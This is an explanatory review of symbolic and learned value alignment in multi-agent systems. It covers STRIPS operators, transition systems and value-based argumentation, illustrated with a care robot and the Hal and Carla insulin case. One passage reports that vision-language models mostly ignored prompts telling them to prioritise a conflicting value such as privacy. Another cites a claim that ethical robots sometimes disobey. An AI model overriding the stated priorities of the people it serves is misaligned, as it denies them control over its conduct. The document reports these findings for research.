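# Symbolic representations of actions and values for value alignment in multi-agent systems, compared with learned approaches

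## Agents, values and the question of alignment

Value alignment is the problem of making artificial agents act in line with human values. The term has no settled definition beyond that. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found that definitions varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents.

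Some researchers write values down explicitly. They describe the world in propositions and actions as changes to those propositions, and they state which changes are better or worse according to a given value. Others fit a model to data about what people prefer or do, or use a language model to make the judgement. Both approaches get harder when several agents share a setting, because the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do, and the agents may hold different values.

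### A robot outside a bathroom door

*Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes an elderly person who lives at home with a robot and is at risk of falling. The robot is too weak to lift anyone, but it can call for help. It has a microphone, several cameras and a radio sensor that can detect breathing through a wall. Suppose the resident has been in the bathroom with the door shut for forty minutes. The robot can open the door and look, which would reveal a fall, or it can wait outside, which respects the resident's privacy. Using the radio sensor would also intrude on that privacy, because it monitors the resident through the closed door.

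The robot is an *agent* because it observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The resident and the nurse whom the robot might call are also agents, so the household is a *multi-agent system*. A *state* describes the world at one moment as the set of propositions that are true then, for example that the door is shut and the resident is on the floor. A *transition* is the step from one state to another that an action produces. When several agents act, their *joint action* (one action from each) determines the next state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as those of the whole evening.

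A *value*, such as safety or privacy, is a standard by which states or actions are better or worse. A transition *promotes* a value if it makes things better by that standard and *demotes* it if it makes them worse. For example, opening the door promotes safety but demotes privacy. An agent's *value system* consists of the values it holds and their relative importance. A *norm* is a rule that permits, forbids or requires actions, or changes their outcomes. Examples are "no cameras in bathrooms" and "call the nurse before entering".

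Models that could serve as planners for such robots already favour some values over others. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 candidate actions in total. By default, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. When the prompt told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default, they chose a wrong action 80% of the time on average. Language models also wrote the scenes and attached the value labels, so some of those errors may be disagreements about labels, although the automatic filter for label quality agreed closely with the two authors who audited it. Even allowing for this, a care home that wants privacy to come first cannot rely on saying so in the prompt.

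*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) puts residents' privacy ahead of the staff's wish to share information about their condition. If a resident insists on walking back alone after therapy, the robot may negotiate, but it should accept the decision and then notify staff. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) goes further and claims that a service robot cannot be truly ethical unless it deliberates explicitly about the implications of its actions and sometimes disobeys as a result. To deliberate this way, a robot needs an explicit representation of its actions and the values they affect.

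### Meaning, importance and choice

Before the robot can decide whether to open the door, someone has to specify what privacy means in this house, how much each party cares about it, and how that meaning and those priorities lead to an action. People easily confuse these three questions.

A value's *grounding* is the rule or function that defines what the value means in a particular domain. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, give the example of a mutual-aid community in which fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. In a second community, volunteers support older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom offer it. The first definition would make those older people unfair, so the second community defines fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. Schulz and colleagues list several understandings of privacy, including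 control over who sees personal information and a flow of information that suits its context. A robot that opens the door, records nothing and tells only the nurse might satisfy the contextual definition but still deny the resident control over who gets the information.

People can agree on what a value means and still disagree about how important it is. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon imagines two people debating whether to raise income tax. One supports the increase because it promotes equality, while the other opposes it because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept the other's argument as sound without changing their mind, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

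Grounding and importance do not determine the decision, even together. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. Efficiency is negative travel time and sustainability is negative fuel cost, so numbers closer to zero are better. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

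| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although the city route is better on the value that matters more to them. A driver who ranked the values strictly, and considered sustainability only to break a tie, would take the city route.

The weighted sum also depends on units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn, so calling one value "twice as important" as another means little until someone has fixed the scales. Converting the travel times from hours to minutes, with everything else unchanged, gives totals of −218 for the city and −253.2 for the highway, which reverses the decision.

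*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses one function for how important a value is to an agent and another for how the agent scores a proposition on that value. Importance serves as a threshold that the score must reach, rather than as a multiplier. An agent who cares a great deal about taste will therefore reject a bad coffee that an agent who cares little about taste would drink.

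Keeping the questions separate is useful in practice. If the resident's daughter and the nurse disagree about the bathroom door, they may mean different things by privacy, weigh it differently, or combine the same weights by different rules. Discussing definitions would help only with the first kind of disagreement.

### What the field takes from psychology

Most of this research takes its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes six features of values. They are beliefs linked to emotion, and they refer to desirable goals. They apply across different actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms and attitudes. They serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. People order them by importance, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides what people do.

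Schwartz names ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and pursuing one's own interests opposite concern for others. An action in pursuit of power, for instance, tends to work against universalism. Schwartz says that people do pursue competing values, but in different acts and at different times.

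The theory appeals to programmers because abstract standards that apply across situations and are ordered by importance translate readily into a ranked set of labels. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, surveyed 57 papers and found that most of those that define values describe them as "abstract principles that guide behaviour". But this translation leaves out feeling, and many papers use only a few of the ten values, which discards the pattern of conflicts that gives the theory much of its content.

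Osman and d'Inverno do not treat Schwartz's list of ten values as definitive, because new applications keep producing new values and because groups in the same line of work differ. The firefighters they worked with in Costa Rica, for example, held different values from those in Catalonia. Privacy is not listed separately among the ten, so the designer of the care robot would have to add it or include it under a broader value. Psychologists also have alternatives to Schwartz's theory, and *Psychology and Value* presents it alongside those of Vernon and Allport, Rokeach, and Gouveia. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) proposed refining the ten-value theory.

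### Judging actions by their results

Schwartz's account does not specify how to tell whether an action accords with a value. Most of the formal work judges an action by the state it produces, which is a consequentialist assumption. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) briefly defines consequentialism as the view that only the outcomes of our actions have moral relevance. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) list it among their four starting assumptions in *Value alignment*, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their own model "fundamentally consequentialist or utilitarian".

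The assumption lets a program compare actions by scoring the states they lead to. But it can miss a wrong in the action itself, as in the bathroom example. Suppose the robot enters without consent, finds the resident well, leaves and shuts the door. If the state records only the door and the resident's health, it is the same before and after, so the intrusion does not affect the score. An ethics of duties would forbid the entry. A consequentialist designer can repair the model by adding the proposition "someone has entered without consent", but must first recognise that it is needed.

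Consequentialism comes in several versions, and anyone building a formal model of it has to choose one. The maximising version requires the best available outcome, which critics find too demanding. Wyner and colleagues formalise a version in which outcomes only have to be good enough, there can be several irreducible values, and acts are evaluated one at a time. This version is also "preferential", meaning that the agent seeks to fulfil its own values. An agent with bad values would therefore meet the standard by acting on them, and Wyner and colleagues state that they are not proposing a machine that finds the best moral position.

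Comparing outcomes overall also presupposes that security and privacy are commensurable, since an agent must at some point trade one against the other. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave open how to combine the two.

### Symbolic and learned

A representation is *symbolic* if it describes things in propositions, rules or labels that a person can read and a program can reason with. For the care robot, a symbolic grounding might specify that a transition demotes privacy if someone enters an occupied bathroom without consent. A *learned judgement* comes from a model fitted to data, without a hand-written definition of the value. For example, a designer could show people pairs of episodes, ask which episode in each pair respected privacy more, and train a model to predict the answers. The model would score episodes that nobody had foreseen, but it might not provide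 a condition that anyone could inspect.

Much of the work on learned approaches uses a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so any past event that still matters, such as a refusal of consent, has to be part of the state.

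A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that gives the highest expected total reward. Researchers can give each value, such as safety or privacy, its own reward function and keep these functions separate until they combine them using weights.

Whether a system represents values explicitly is a separate question from whether it is symbolic or learned. Morgan and Wyner describe a logic program for allocating school places that aims at educational equality. Its rules refer to grades and disabilities, but equality itself appears nowhere in the program. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train neural networks to produce a separate score for each named value, so the labels are explicit even though the groundings are learned. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based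 Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts explicit systems, which express values or principles in a form that allows ethical evaluation, with implicit ones, which learn aligned behaviour through imitation or teaching. A system that learned by imitation might behave well at the bathroom door and still be unable to tell the resident's family which value it put first.

### From value-based argument to value awareness

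Giving such an account is part of what Nardine Osman, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, calls *value awareness*. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines a value-aware system as one that identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and uses it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. For a single agent, abiding by values mostly concerns how it makes decisions, while for a society of agents, researchers have studied norms. In one collaboration, doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona are labelling patient cases according to whether a treatment promotes or demotes beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy or justice, and an algorithm will search for formulas that fit their labels. Explanation is the weakest part so far, and Osman calls research on it underdeveloped.

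The programme draws on two decades of work. Bench-Capon circulated value-based argumentation in 2002 and published it in a journal in 2003. In this framework, whether an attack on an argument succeeds depends on how the audience ranks the values at stake. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) then attached values to transitions between states, in a model where the agents' joint action determines the next state. At a 2019 workshop, Sierra and colleagues presented a formal measure of how well a norm aligns with a value, and they released the paper more widely in 2021. Papers on reasoning with values were few until 2015, by Morgan and Wyner's count, and much more numerous by 2023, when a dedicated workshop on value engineering began. Learned value systems are the newest strand. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from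 Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) inferred a shared grounding and several distinct value systems from data on real train travellers' choices. The 2026 papers extend the approach to sequences of decisions, including simulated firefighting and driving on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

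## Describing an action by the change of state it causes

To determine whether opening the bathroom door promotes safety, a program needs a description of what opening the door does. Wyner and colleagues take their description from STRIPS, a planning program for robots that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) introduced. STRIPS searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which a goal holds. It plans without moving the robot, using only descriptions of actions, which Nilsson and Fikes call *operators*.

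### One operator, step by step

In the version that Wyner and colleagues use, an operator consists of four sets of propositions. Two of them give the conditions under which the action is possible, and two list what it changes. An operator for the care robot might look like this:

| Set | "Open the bathroom door" |
|---|---|
| Must be true | robot at door, door shut |
| Must be false | door locked |
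| Becomes true | robot can see inside |
| Becomes false | door shut |

Suppose the current state is {robot at door, door shut, resident on floor, light on}. Both propositions in the first row are in the state, and "door locked" is not, so the robot can open the door. To get the next state, the planner deletes "door shut" and adds "robot can see inside". The result is {robot at door, resident on floor, light on, robot can see inside}.

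The four sets in the table are, in order, T, F, A and D. The operator applies in a state s if every member of T is in s and no member of F is. The successor state is then (s \ D) ∪ A, which is s with the members of D removed and then the members of A added.

A state lists only what is true, and the planner treats anything missing from the list as false. The list therefore describes the world, not the robot's knowledge of it. From outside the door, the robot cannot tell whether "resident on floor" belongs in the state, so it must consider two possible starting states. The operator applies in both but leads to different successor states.

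Planning consists of chaining operators. If "call the nurse" requires that the robot can see inside and that the resident is on the floor, the robot cannot call from the starting state, but it can after opening the door. A planner given the goal "nurse called" would find this two-step plan.

### Inertia and the frame problem

The operator for opening the door does not include the light or the resident's position, and both stayed as they were. The rule that an action leaves unchanged whatever its operator does not include is called *inertia*. A program that reasons in ordinary logic must be given this rule explicitly.

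The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving it changed its colour. Ruling this out requires frame axioms, which state that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. Since most actions don't change most properties, M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms. A household robot with 20 actions and 50 propositions would need nearly a thousand. The *frame problem* is how to avoid writing them all.

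Nilsson and Fikes avoided the frame problem by computing the next state outside the logic. STRIPS copies the old state and makes the listed changes, and it uses logical proof only to answer questions within a single state, such as whether an action's conditions hold. Other researchers wanted a solution inside logic, which was harder because the rule "things stay as they are" has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as an object changing colour when it is moved into a pot of paint. Logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn when an exception turns up now handle this well enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

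A description of an action must also account for its indirect effects. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves the spoon in the cup. Nilsson and Fikes considered a similar case, in which whether two boxes are next to each other depends on their positions, so moving one box can make a stored fact false. They stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on, and discarded it when any of those was removed. This works only for dependencies that someone has recorded.

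Inertia also preserves unwanted propositions. In an example from Wyner and colleagues, two plans reach the same goal, but only one includes an action that deletes one of these. The other plan leaves it true in the final state, even in their value-filtered version of STRIPS, which restricts what an action may add. The care robot's plan has the same flaw. After the robot has called the nurse, "robot can see inside" remains true until some action makes it false.

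### When others act at the same time

An operator of this kind has a fixed list of effects, which is a problem when the effects depend on what another agent is doing. In *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, Boutilier and Brafman (2011) describe two agents who have to move a large set of blocks to another room. They put the blocks on a table, and each agent can lift one side. If both lift together, the table rises with the blocks on it. If only one lifts, the blocks slide off. No single list of effects for "lift my side" is correct, and putting the two lifts in sequence does not help, because the blocks fall at the first lift.

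One remedy is to write a separate operator for every joint action. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and most of the operators would be redundant, since one agent lifting a table seldom affects another picking up a block across the room. Planning also becomes clumsy, because whenever the plan needs one agent to act, the planner has to commit every other agent to a specific action at that moment, even if their actions make no difference.

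Boutilier and Brafman instead add conditions about simultaneous actions to the individual operators. Their operator for lowering one side of a table always makes that side go down. It also makes everything on the table fall off, unless someone lowers the other side at the same time. Actions that do not interact need no such conditions.

The modeller still has to find the interactions between actions. Suppose the robot pushes the bathroom door open while the resident pushes it shut. One operator makes "door shut" false and the other makes it true, so together they have no consistent result. A program can detect the clash, but someone has to decide whether the resident's action takes effect or the model should forbid the combination.

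Boutilier and Brafman's planner also assumes that a central controller chooses every agent's actions and that there is some way to synchronize the agents. But the resident and the nurse choose their own actions, so a model of their household has to give the result of every combination of choices, including those the robot would never have planned.

### The transition system, part by part

Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe an action by the change of state it causes, using an *action-based alternating transition system* (AATS), a structure from earlier work by Wooldridge and van der Hoek. An AATS has eight kinds of component. The right-hand column below applies them to an example from *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007), in which two trains running in opposite directions share a single track through a tunnel.

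| Component | Meaning | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| States, Q | A finite set of possible situations | Nine combinations of the trains' positions |
| Initial state, q₀ | The state in which the system starts | Both trains away from the tunnel |
| Agents, Ag | Everyone who can act | The eastbound and westbound trains |
| Action sets, Acᵢ | The actions of each agent i, with no action shared between agents | Each train can move or stay |
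| Preconditions, ρ | For each action, the states in which it is possible | A train can move unless the two have crashed |
| Transition function, τ | The next state for each state and joint action | The table below |
| Propositions, Φ | The basic facts that the model can express | Away, waiting or in the tunnel, for each train |
| Interpretation, π | Which propositions are true in each state | In q₀, both "away" propositions |

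The transition function is partial, so a joint action has no result in states where it is impossible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values for each agent and a function that labels each transition as promoting, demoting or not affecting each value.

A train that moves goes from away to waiting, from waiting into the tunnel, and from the tunnel to away. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, set out all the transitions, which look like this with the positions written in full (eastbound train first):

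| State | Both stay | Only west moves | Only east moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: away, away | q₀ | q₁ | q₃ | q₅ |
| q₁: away, waiting | q₁ | q₂ | q₅ | q₆ |
| q₂: away, in tunnel | q₂ | q₀ | q₆ | q₃ |
| q₃: waiting, away | q₃ | q₅ | q₄ | q₇ |
| q₄: in tunnel, away | q₄ | q₇ | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₅: waiting, waiting | q₅ | q₆ | q₇ | q₈ |
| q₆: waiting, in tunnel | q₆ | q₃ | q₈ | q₄ |
| q₇: in tunnel, waiting | q₇ | q₈ | q₁ | q₂ |
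| q₈: in tunnel, in tunnel (crash) | q₈ | – | – | – |

In q₆ the eastbound train is waiting and the westbound train is in the tunnel. If only the eastbound train moves, they crash. If both move, the westbound train leaves as the eastbound train enters, which is safe in the model but might not be on a real railway. The eastbound train does the same thing in both cases, so it cannot judge its own action without considering what the westbound train will do.

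### What listing everything costs

The table for the trains fits on a page, but tables of this kind grow quickly. Each proposition can be true or false, so 10 propositions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Three agents with four actions each have 4³ = 64 joint actions. Together, these states and joint actions give up to 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 transitions, each of which may need a label for every value. Five values could therefore require 327,680 labels. An eleventh proposition would double the maximum number of labels, and a fourth agent with four actions would quadruple it.

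A model is usually much smaller than this maximum. The train example has six propositions, which would allow 64 states and 256 combinations of state and joint action. But each train is in exactly one place at a time, so only nine states can occur. Preconditions also rule out moving after a crash, which leaves 33 transitions. A program can find the reachable states by following the possible transitions from the initial state, without listing the rest.

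Six STRIPS-style operators, three for each train, generate the whole table, so nobody has to write out even those 33 by hand. For this to work, the operator for leaving the tunnel must require the other train to be outside it. Operators can also contain variables, so a single "pick up x from y" covers every object and place.

If some agents are interchangeable, a model can count how many of them choose each action and ignore which ones they are. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a network of identical sensors that raises an alarm when enough of them detect something. Twenty sensors that each either signal or stay silent have 1,048,576 joint actions, but only 21 possible counts. Similarly, three interchangeable agents with four actions each have 64 joint actions, but only 20 possible sets of counts.

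Counting only how many agents take each action saves nothing when the agents all do different things, as a robot, a nurse and a resident do. It can also remove information that a value depends on. For example, if the next state depends only on how many assistants cleaned a room, it cannot record which ones cleaned it, and a value such as a fair division of work needs that information.

Compact descriptions also reduce the writing without necessarily reducing the computation. If a house has ten lights, each with its own switch, all 1,024 combinations are reachable, so following the transitions excludes none of them. Pedersen and colleagues cite a result on how long it takes to check what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. For a model that lists everything explicitly, this time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the model may be enormous. For one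 compact modelling language, it can grow exponentially with the length of the description. Modellers also still have to label the transitions or supply a rule for labelling them, because an operator for opening doors does not determine whether opening one demotes privacy.

### What the propositions leave out

The choice of propositions also determines which consequences can affect an action's score. The robot's entry without consent did not affect the score because no proposition described it, and effects on other people can be left out in the same way. If the model has no proposition about visitors, exposing the resident to a visitor in the hall cannot count against opening the door.

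Atkinson and Bench-Capon give an abstract example of two agents who model the same situation differently. The first agent's model uses three propositions and has eight states. The second's uses two and has four, so it cannot distinguish some states that the first can. In one case, a joint action promotes a value in the second agent's model but demotes the same value in the first's, because the action leads to a state in which the third proposition is false. The second model also lacks one of the first agent's other values. Ranking their values identically would not make the agents agree, because they would still disagree about what the action does.

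Real machines have failed in this way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but splashes them because its model does not cover puddles. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product was in use in Asia. Gaps in a model can also rule out good options. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the cars' models did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds. The developers later added it.

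Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it infeasible to anticipate every side effect at design time, and two old problems in describing actions help to explain why. The qualification problem is that we can't list every condition an action needs in order to work. For a door to open, it must be unlocked, but it must also not be swollen with damp or blocked by a towel. The ramification problem is that we can't list all of an action's indirect consequences either.

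Adding every possible proposition doesn't solve the problem either, even ignoring the extra work, because which effects are relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant effect may be that it can now fill the cup, if it is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is exposed, if it is cleaning. Inertia, the assumption that most things stay the same, also depends on a sensible choice of propositions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. If a model includes a proposition for each particle stating that it is a fridgeon, switching the fridge on or off changes almost all of the model's propositions, and the assumption is false.

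Some planning research tries to limit side effects without listing each unwanted outcome. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by how a plan affects the agency of other agents in the same environment. It then translates the task into an ordinary search for a plan that minimizes a numerical objective, which includes side effects. This could keep a robot from parking in front of the only exit even if nobody had thought to forbid it, but only if the model represents exits and who can use them. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that underspecified objectives may become an important problem for future symbolic planners, and calls on planning researchers to develop algorithms for it.

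A larger vocabulary only partly solves the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may detect the scratch it has just made on a wall but have no information that anyone objects to it. The robot would then correctly record "wall scratched" in its state and continue to scratch walls.

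## Marking which changes promote a value, and arguing about what to do

For the robot to stop scratching walls, its model must mark a scratched wall as worse than an unscratched one. The AATS does this with the function that labels transitions, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon call δ. Given two states and a value, δ returns + if moving from the first state to the second promotes the value, − if it demotes the value, and = if it is neutral. If q is the state in which the bathroom door is shut and r is the state in which the robot has opened it, then δ(q, r, safety) is + and δ(q, r, privacy) is −.

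A mark describes a change from one state to another, so a state has no mark of its own. For example, having a nurse in the house promotes safety only if there was no nurse there before. The mark also doesn't depend on how the change came about, so a nurse entering without consent affects the mark only if the states include a proposition about consent.

Three marks can't express degree either, so a scratch and a hole in the wall both get a minus. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gave each value a function that returned a number from −1 to 1, but the arguments an agent could make depended only on whether that number was above or below zero.

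### From a mark to an argument

Opening the door gets a plus for one value and a minus for another, so the robot can't decide what to do from the marks alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat each mark as a possible reason, which an agent can put forward and others can challenge.

A traditional argument about action goes, "I have to be in London at 4.15, and the 2.30 train gets there at 4.15, so I'll catch the 2.30." Atkinson and colleagues point out that someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because another train might do just as well, catching this one might rule out something better, or the trip might have bad side effects. They therefore follow the philosopher Douglas Walton in treating such an argument as a presumption in favour of acting, which stands unless someone raises a critical question that has no satisfactory answer.

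Walton's version refers to the agent's "goal", which Atkinson and colleagues found ambiguous. Suppose someone in Liverpool takes a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving for Australia. The goal could be to be in London, to see the friend, or to do what friendship requires. Each goal allows different alternatives to the train journey. Driving would also get the traveller to London, meeting at Heathrow would allow a farewell, and a phone call with an apology might be enough for the friendship.

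Their scheme separates these three things. In words, it is: in circumstances R, do action A, because it leads to new circumstances S, in which goal G holds, and this promotes value V. The formal version uses the AATS, where τ gives the next state and π gives the propositions that are true in a state. With simplified letters, it looks like this:

| Part of the scheme | Formal condition | The robot's argument |
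|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The initial state q₀ is q | The door is shut and the resident is on the floor |
| Action | Agent i does its part, αᵢ, of joint action j | The robot opens the door while the others do nothing |
| New circumstances | τ(q, j) = r | The door is open |
| Goal | p is in π(r) but not in π(q) | "Robot can see inside" becomes true |
| Value | δ(q, r, v) = + for some value v that i holds | Safety |

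A negative version of the scheme supports an action because it avoids circumstances that would demote a value.

The formal version is weaker than the version in words because it does not require any connection between the goal and the value. Suppose opening the door also switches on the bathroom light. An argument for opening the door to turn on the light, for the sake of safety, would then meet every condition in the table, even though the light is not what makes the change safer.

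### Sixteen ways to object

Splitting up the goal and spelling out the circumstances turned Walton's four critical questions into sixteen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort them into three stages of reasoning. In *problem formulation*, the agents decide which facts, actions and values are relevant, and build the AATS. In *epistemic reasoning*, they work out which state of the AATS they are in. In *action selection*, they compare the arguments for and against each action.

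| Stage | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 2: Does the action have the stated consequences? 3: Do these include the goal? 4: Does the goal promote the value? 12–15: Are the circumstances, action, consequences and goal possible? 16: Is the value legitimate? |
| Epistemic reasoning | 1: Are the circumstances as described? |
| Action selection | 5–7: Would another action have the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? 8: Does the action have a side effect that demotes the value? 9: Does it demote another value? 10: Does it promote another value? 11: Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

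Because the outcome depends on a joint action, there is also a seventeenth question, about whether the other agents will do their part.

Each question corresponds to a condition that a program can check. Four of them, applied to an argument for going from q to r by joint action j in order to promote v, are:

- Question 1: q₀ is not q, and αᵢ is not possible in q₀.
- Question 4: δ(q, r, v) is not +.
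- Question 7: there is another joint action k, leading to a state s, for which δ(q, s, v) is +.
- Question 9: there is another value w for which δ(q, r, w) is −.

The privacy objection to opening the door comes under question 9. Question 7 could lead the robot to knock and ask whether the resident is all right, if the model includes that action. The formal condition for question 1 covers fewer cases than the question as worded. For example, if the resident is well and the robot wrongly believes there has been a fall, the circumstances are not as described, but the condition does not hold because the robot can still open the door.

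Sorting objections this way helps identify how to resolve them. Atkinson and colleagues suggest settling factual disputes by investigation or by asking an authority, and disputes about representation by agreeing on a shared vocabulary. Both kinds should be settled before any dispute about what is best, which may need negotiation, an agreed ranking of values, or someone entitled to decide. In government, for instance, advisers establish the facts and ministers choose between actions based on their values.

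Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that two agents who agree about what is relevant and what the facts are will generate the same arguments. If the nurse and the resident's daughter agree on both and still disagree about the door, they must be ranking safety and privacy differently.

### When an attack succeeds

The method for evaluating the arguments comes from Bench-Capon and builds on work by Phan Minh Dung, who represented a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A *value-based argumentation framework* adds a set of values and assigns one to each argument. An *audience* is anyone who ranks those values. Argument A *defeats* argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

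An attack therefore always succeeds when both arguments have the same value. In a medical example from Atkinson and colleagues, one agent proposes aspirin to promote the safety of a patient at risk of blood clots. Another objects, also on grounds of safety, that the patient has a history of gastritis and that aspirin would cause dangerous acidity. Ranking safety against cost cannot defeat this objection, but disputing its facts could. It assumes that no drug to reduce stomach acid is available, and a third agent believes that one is.

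An audience can accept a set of arguments together if no member defeats another and the members defeat any outside argument that defeats one of them. The set is a *preferred extension*, or accepted set, if the audience can't add more arguments without breaking these conditions. It may contain both an argument and its attacker if the attack fails.

Cycles of attacks cause some frameworks to have several accepted sets and others to have only an empty one. If three arguments with the same value attack one another in a circle, accepting any of them leads to a contradiction, so the audience can't accept any. With four in a circle, the audience can accept either pair of alternate arguments but has no reason to choose one pair over the other. If the arguments in a circle have different values and the audience ranks those values, at least one argument attacks another whose value ranks higher. That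 attack fails, which breaks the circle. Bench-Capon concludes that a framework with no cycle of attacks within a single value has exactly one accepted set for each ranking of the values, and that this set is not empty.

A program can find the set by accepting every undefeated argument, removing those arguments and everything they defeat, and repeating with what is left.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

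Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply all of this to a problem from legal philosophy in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, also a diabetic, has insulin in her house, but Hal has no permission to enter. Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he were too poor to pay, since nobody should die because of poverty. Christie concluded that Hal therefore can't be obliged to pay even when he is able to.

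Three propositions describe each person: they have insulin, they have money, and they are alive. Since anyone with insulin lives, each person can be in one of six states, so the pair has 36 possible joint states. Hal starts without insulin and Carla with it, so there are four possible starting states, depending on who has money. The values are each person's life and freedom. A transition demotes a person's life if they die, and their freedom if they run out of money.

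Suppose Hal has money and Carla has none. Compensating Carla means buying insulin and giving it to her. The relevant transitions are:

| State | Joint action | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both do nothing | Hal dies | − for Hal's life |
| Start | Hal takes the insulin | Hal has insulin, Carla has none | Neutral |
| After taking | Both do nothing | Carla dies | − for Carla's life |
| After taking | Hal compensates Carla | Both have insulin, neither has money | − for Hal's freedom |

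Atkinson and Bench-Capon construct thirteen arguments to cover all four starting states. Some are factual, such as "Carla has money". These have the value "truth", which every audience ranks first, because people can choose what to want but not what is the case. Here the facts eliminate the arguments that depend on Carla having money or Hal having none. Four arguments remain, and they keep their original numbers:

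- A1: Hal should take the insulin, to avoid his own death. Its value is Hal's life.
- A2: Hal should not take the insulin, to avoid Carla's death. Its value is Carla's life, and it attacks A1.
- A3: Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla, which keeps her alive. Its value is Carla's life, and it attacks A2.
- A12: Hal should take the insulin and not compensate Carla, to keep his money. Its value is Hal's freedom, and it attacks A3.

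Atkinson and Bench-Capon's text has A12 attacking a different argument, but their results require it to attack A3, the argument that it contradicts.

One audience treats the two people equally and ranks both lives above both freedoms. For this audience, A12's attack on A3 fails because Carla's life outranks Hal's freedom. A3 then defeats A2, which has the same value, and no other argument defeats A1. The accepted set is {A1, A3, A12}, so Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla. A12 remains in the set as a reason against paying, but it does not affect the decision.

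A selfish Hal ranks his own life first, then his own freedom, then Carla's life, then her freedom. Now A12 defeats A3, so nothing defeats A2. But A2's attack on A1 fails, because Hal ranks his life above Carla's. The accepted set is {A1, A2, A12}, so Hal takes the insulin, keeps his money and lets Carla die. If he still ranked his own life first but put Carla's life second and his own freedom third, he would pay.

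The other starting states give different results:

| Who has money | Equal treatment | Selfish Hal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Do not take the insulin | Take it |
| Only Carla | Take it | Take it |
| Only Hal | Take it and compensate | Take it, do not compensate |
| Both | Take it, and compensate or not | Take it, do not compensate |

When both have money, the argument for compensating Carla and the argument for letting her buy her own replacement attack each other. An audience that values both people's freedom equally has no reason to reject either attack, so there are two accepted sets of arguments. When the arguments in a cycle promote different values, the audience can break the cycle only by ranking one value above the other.

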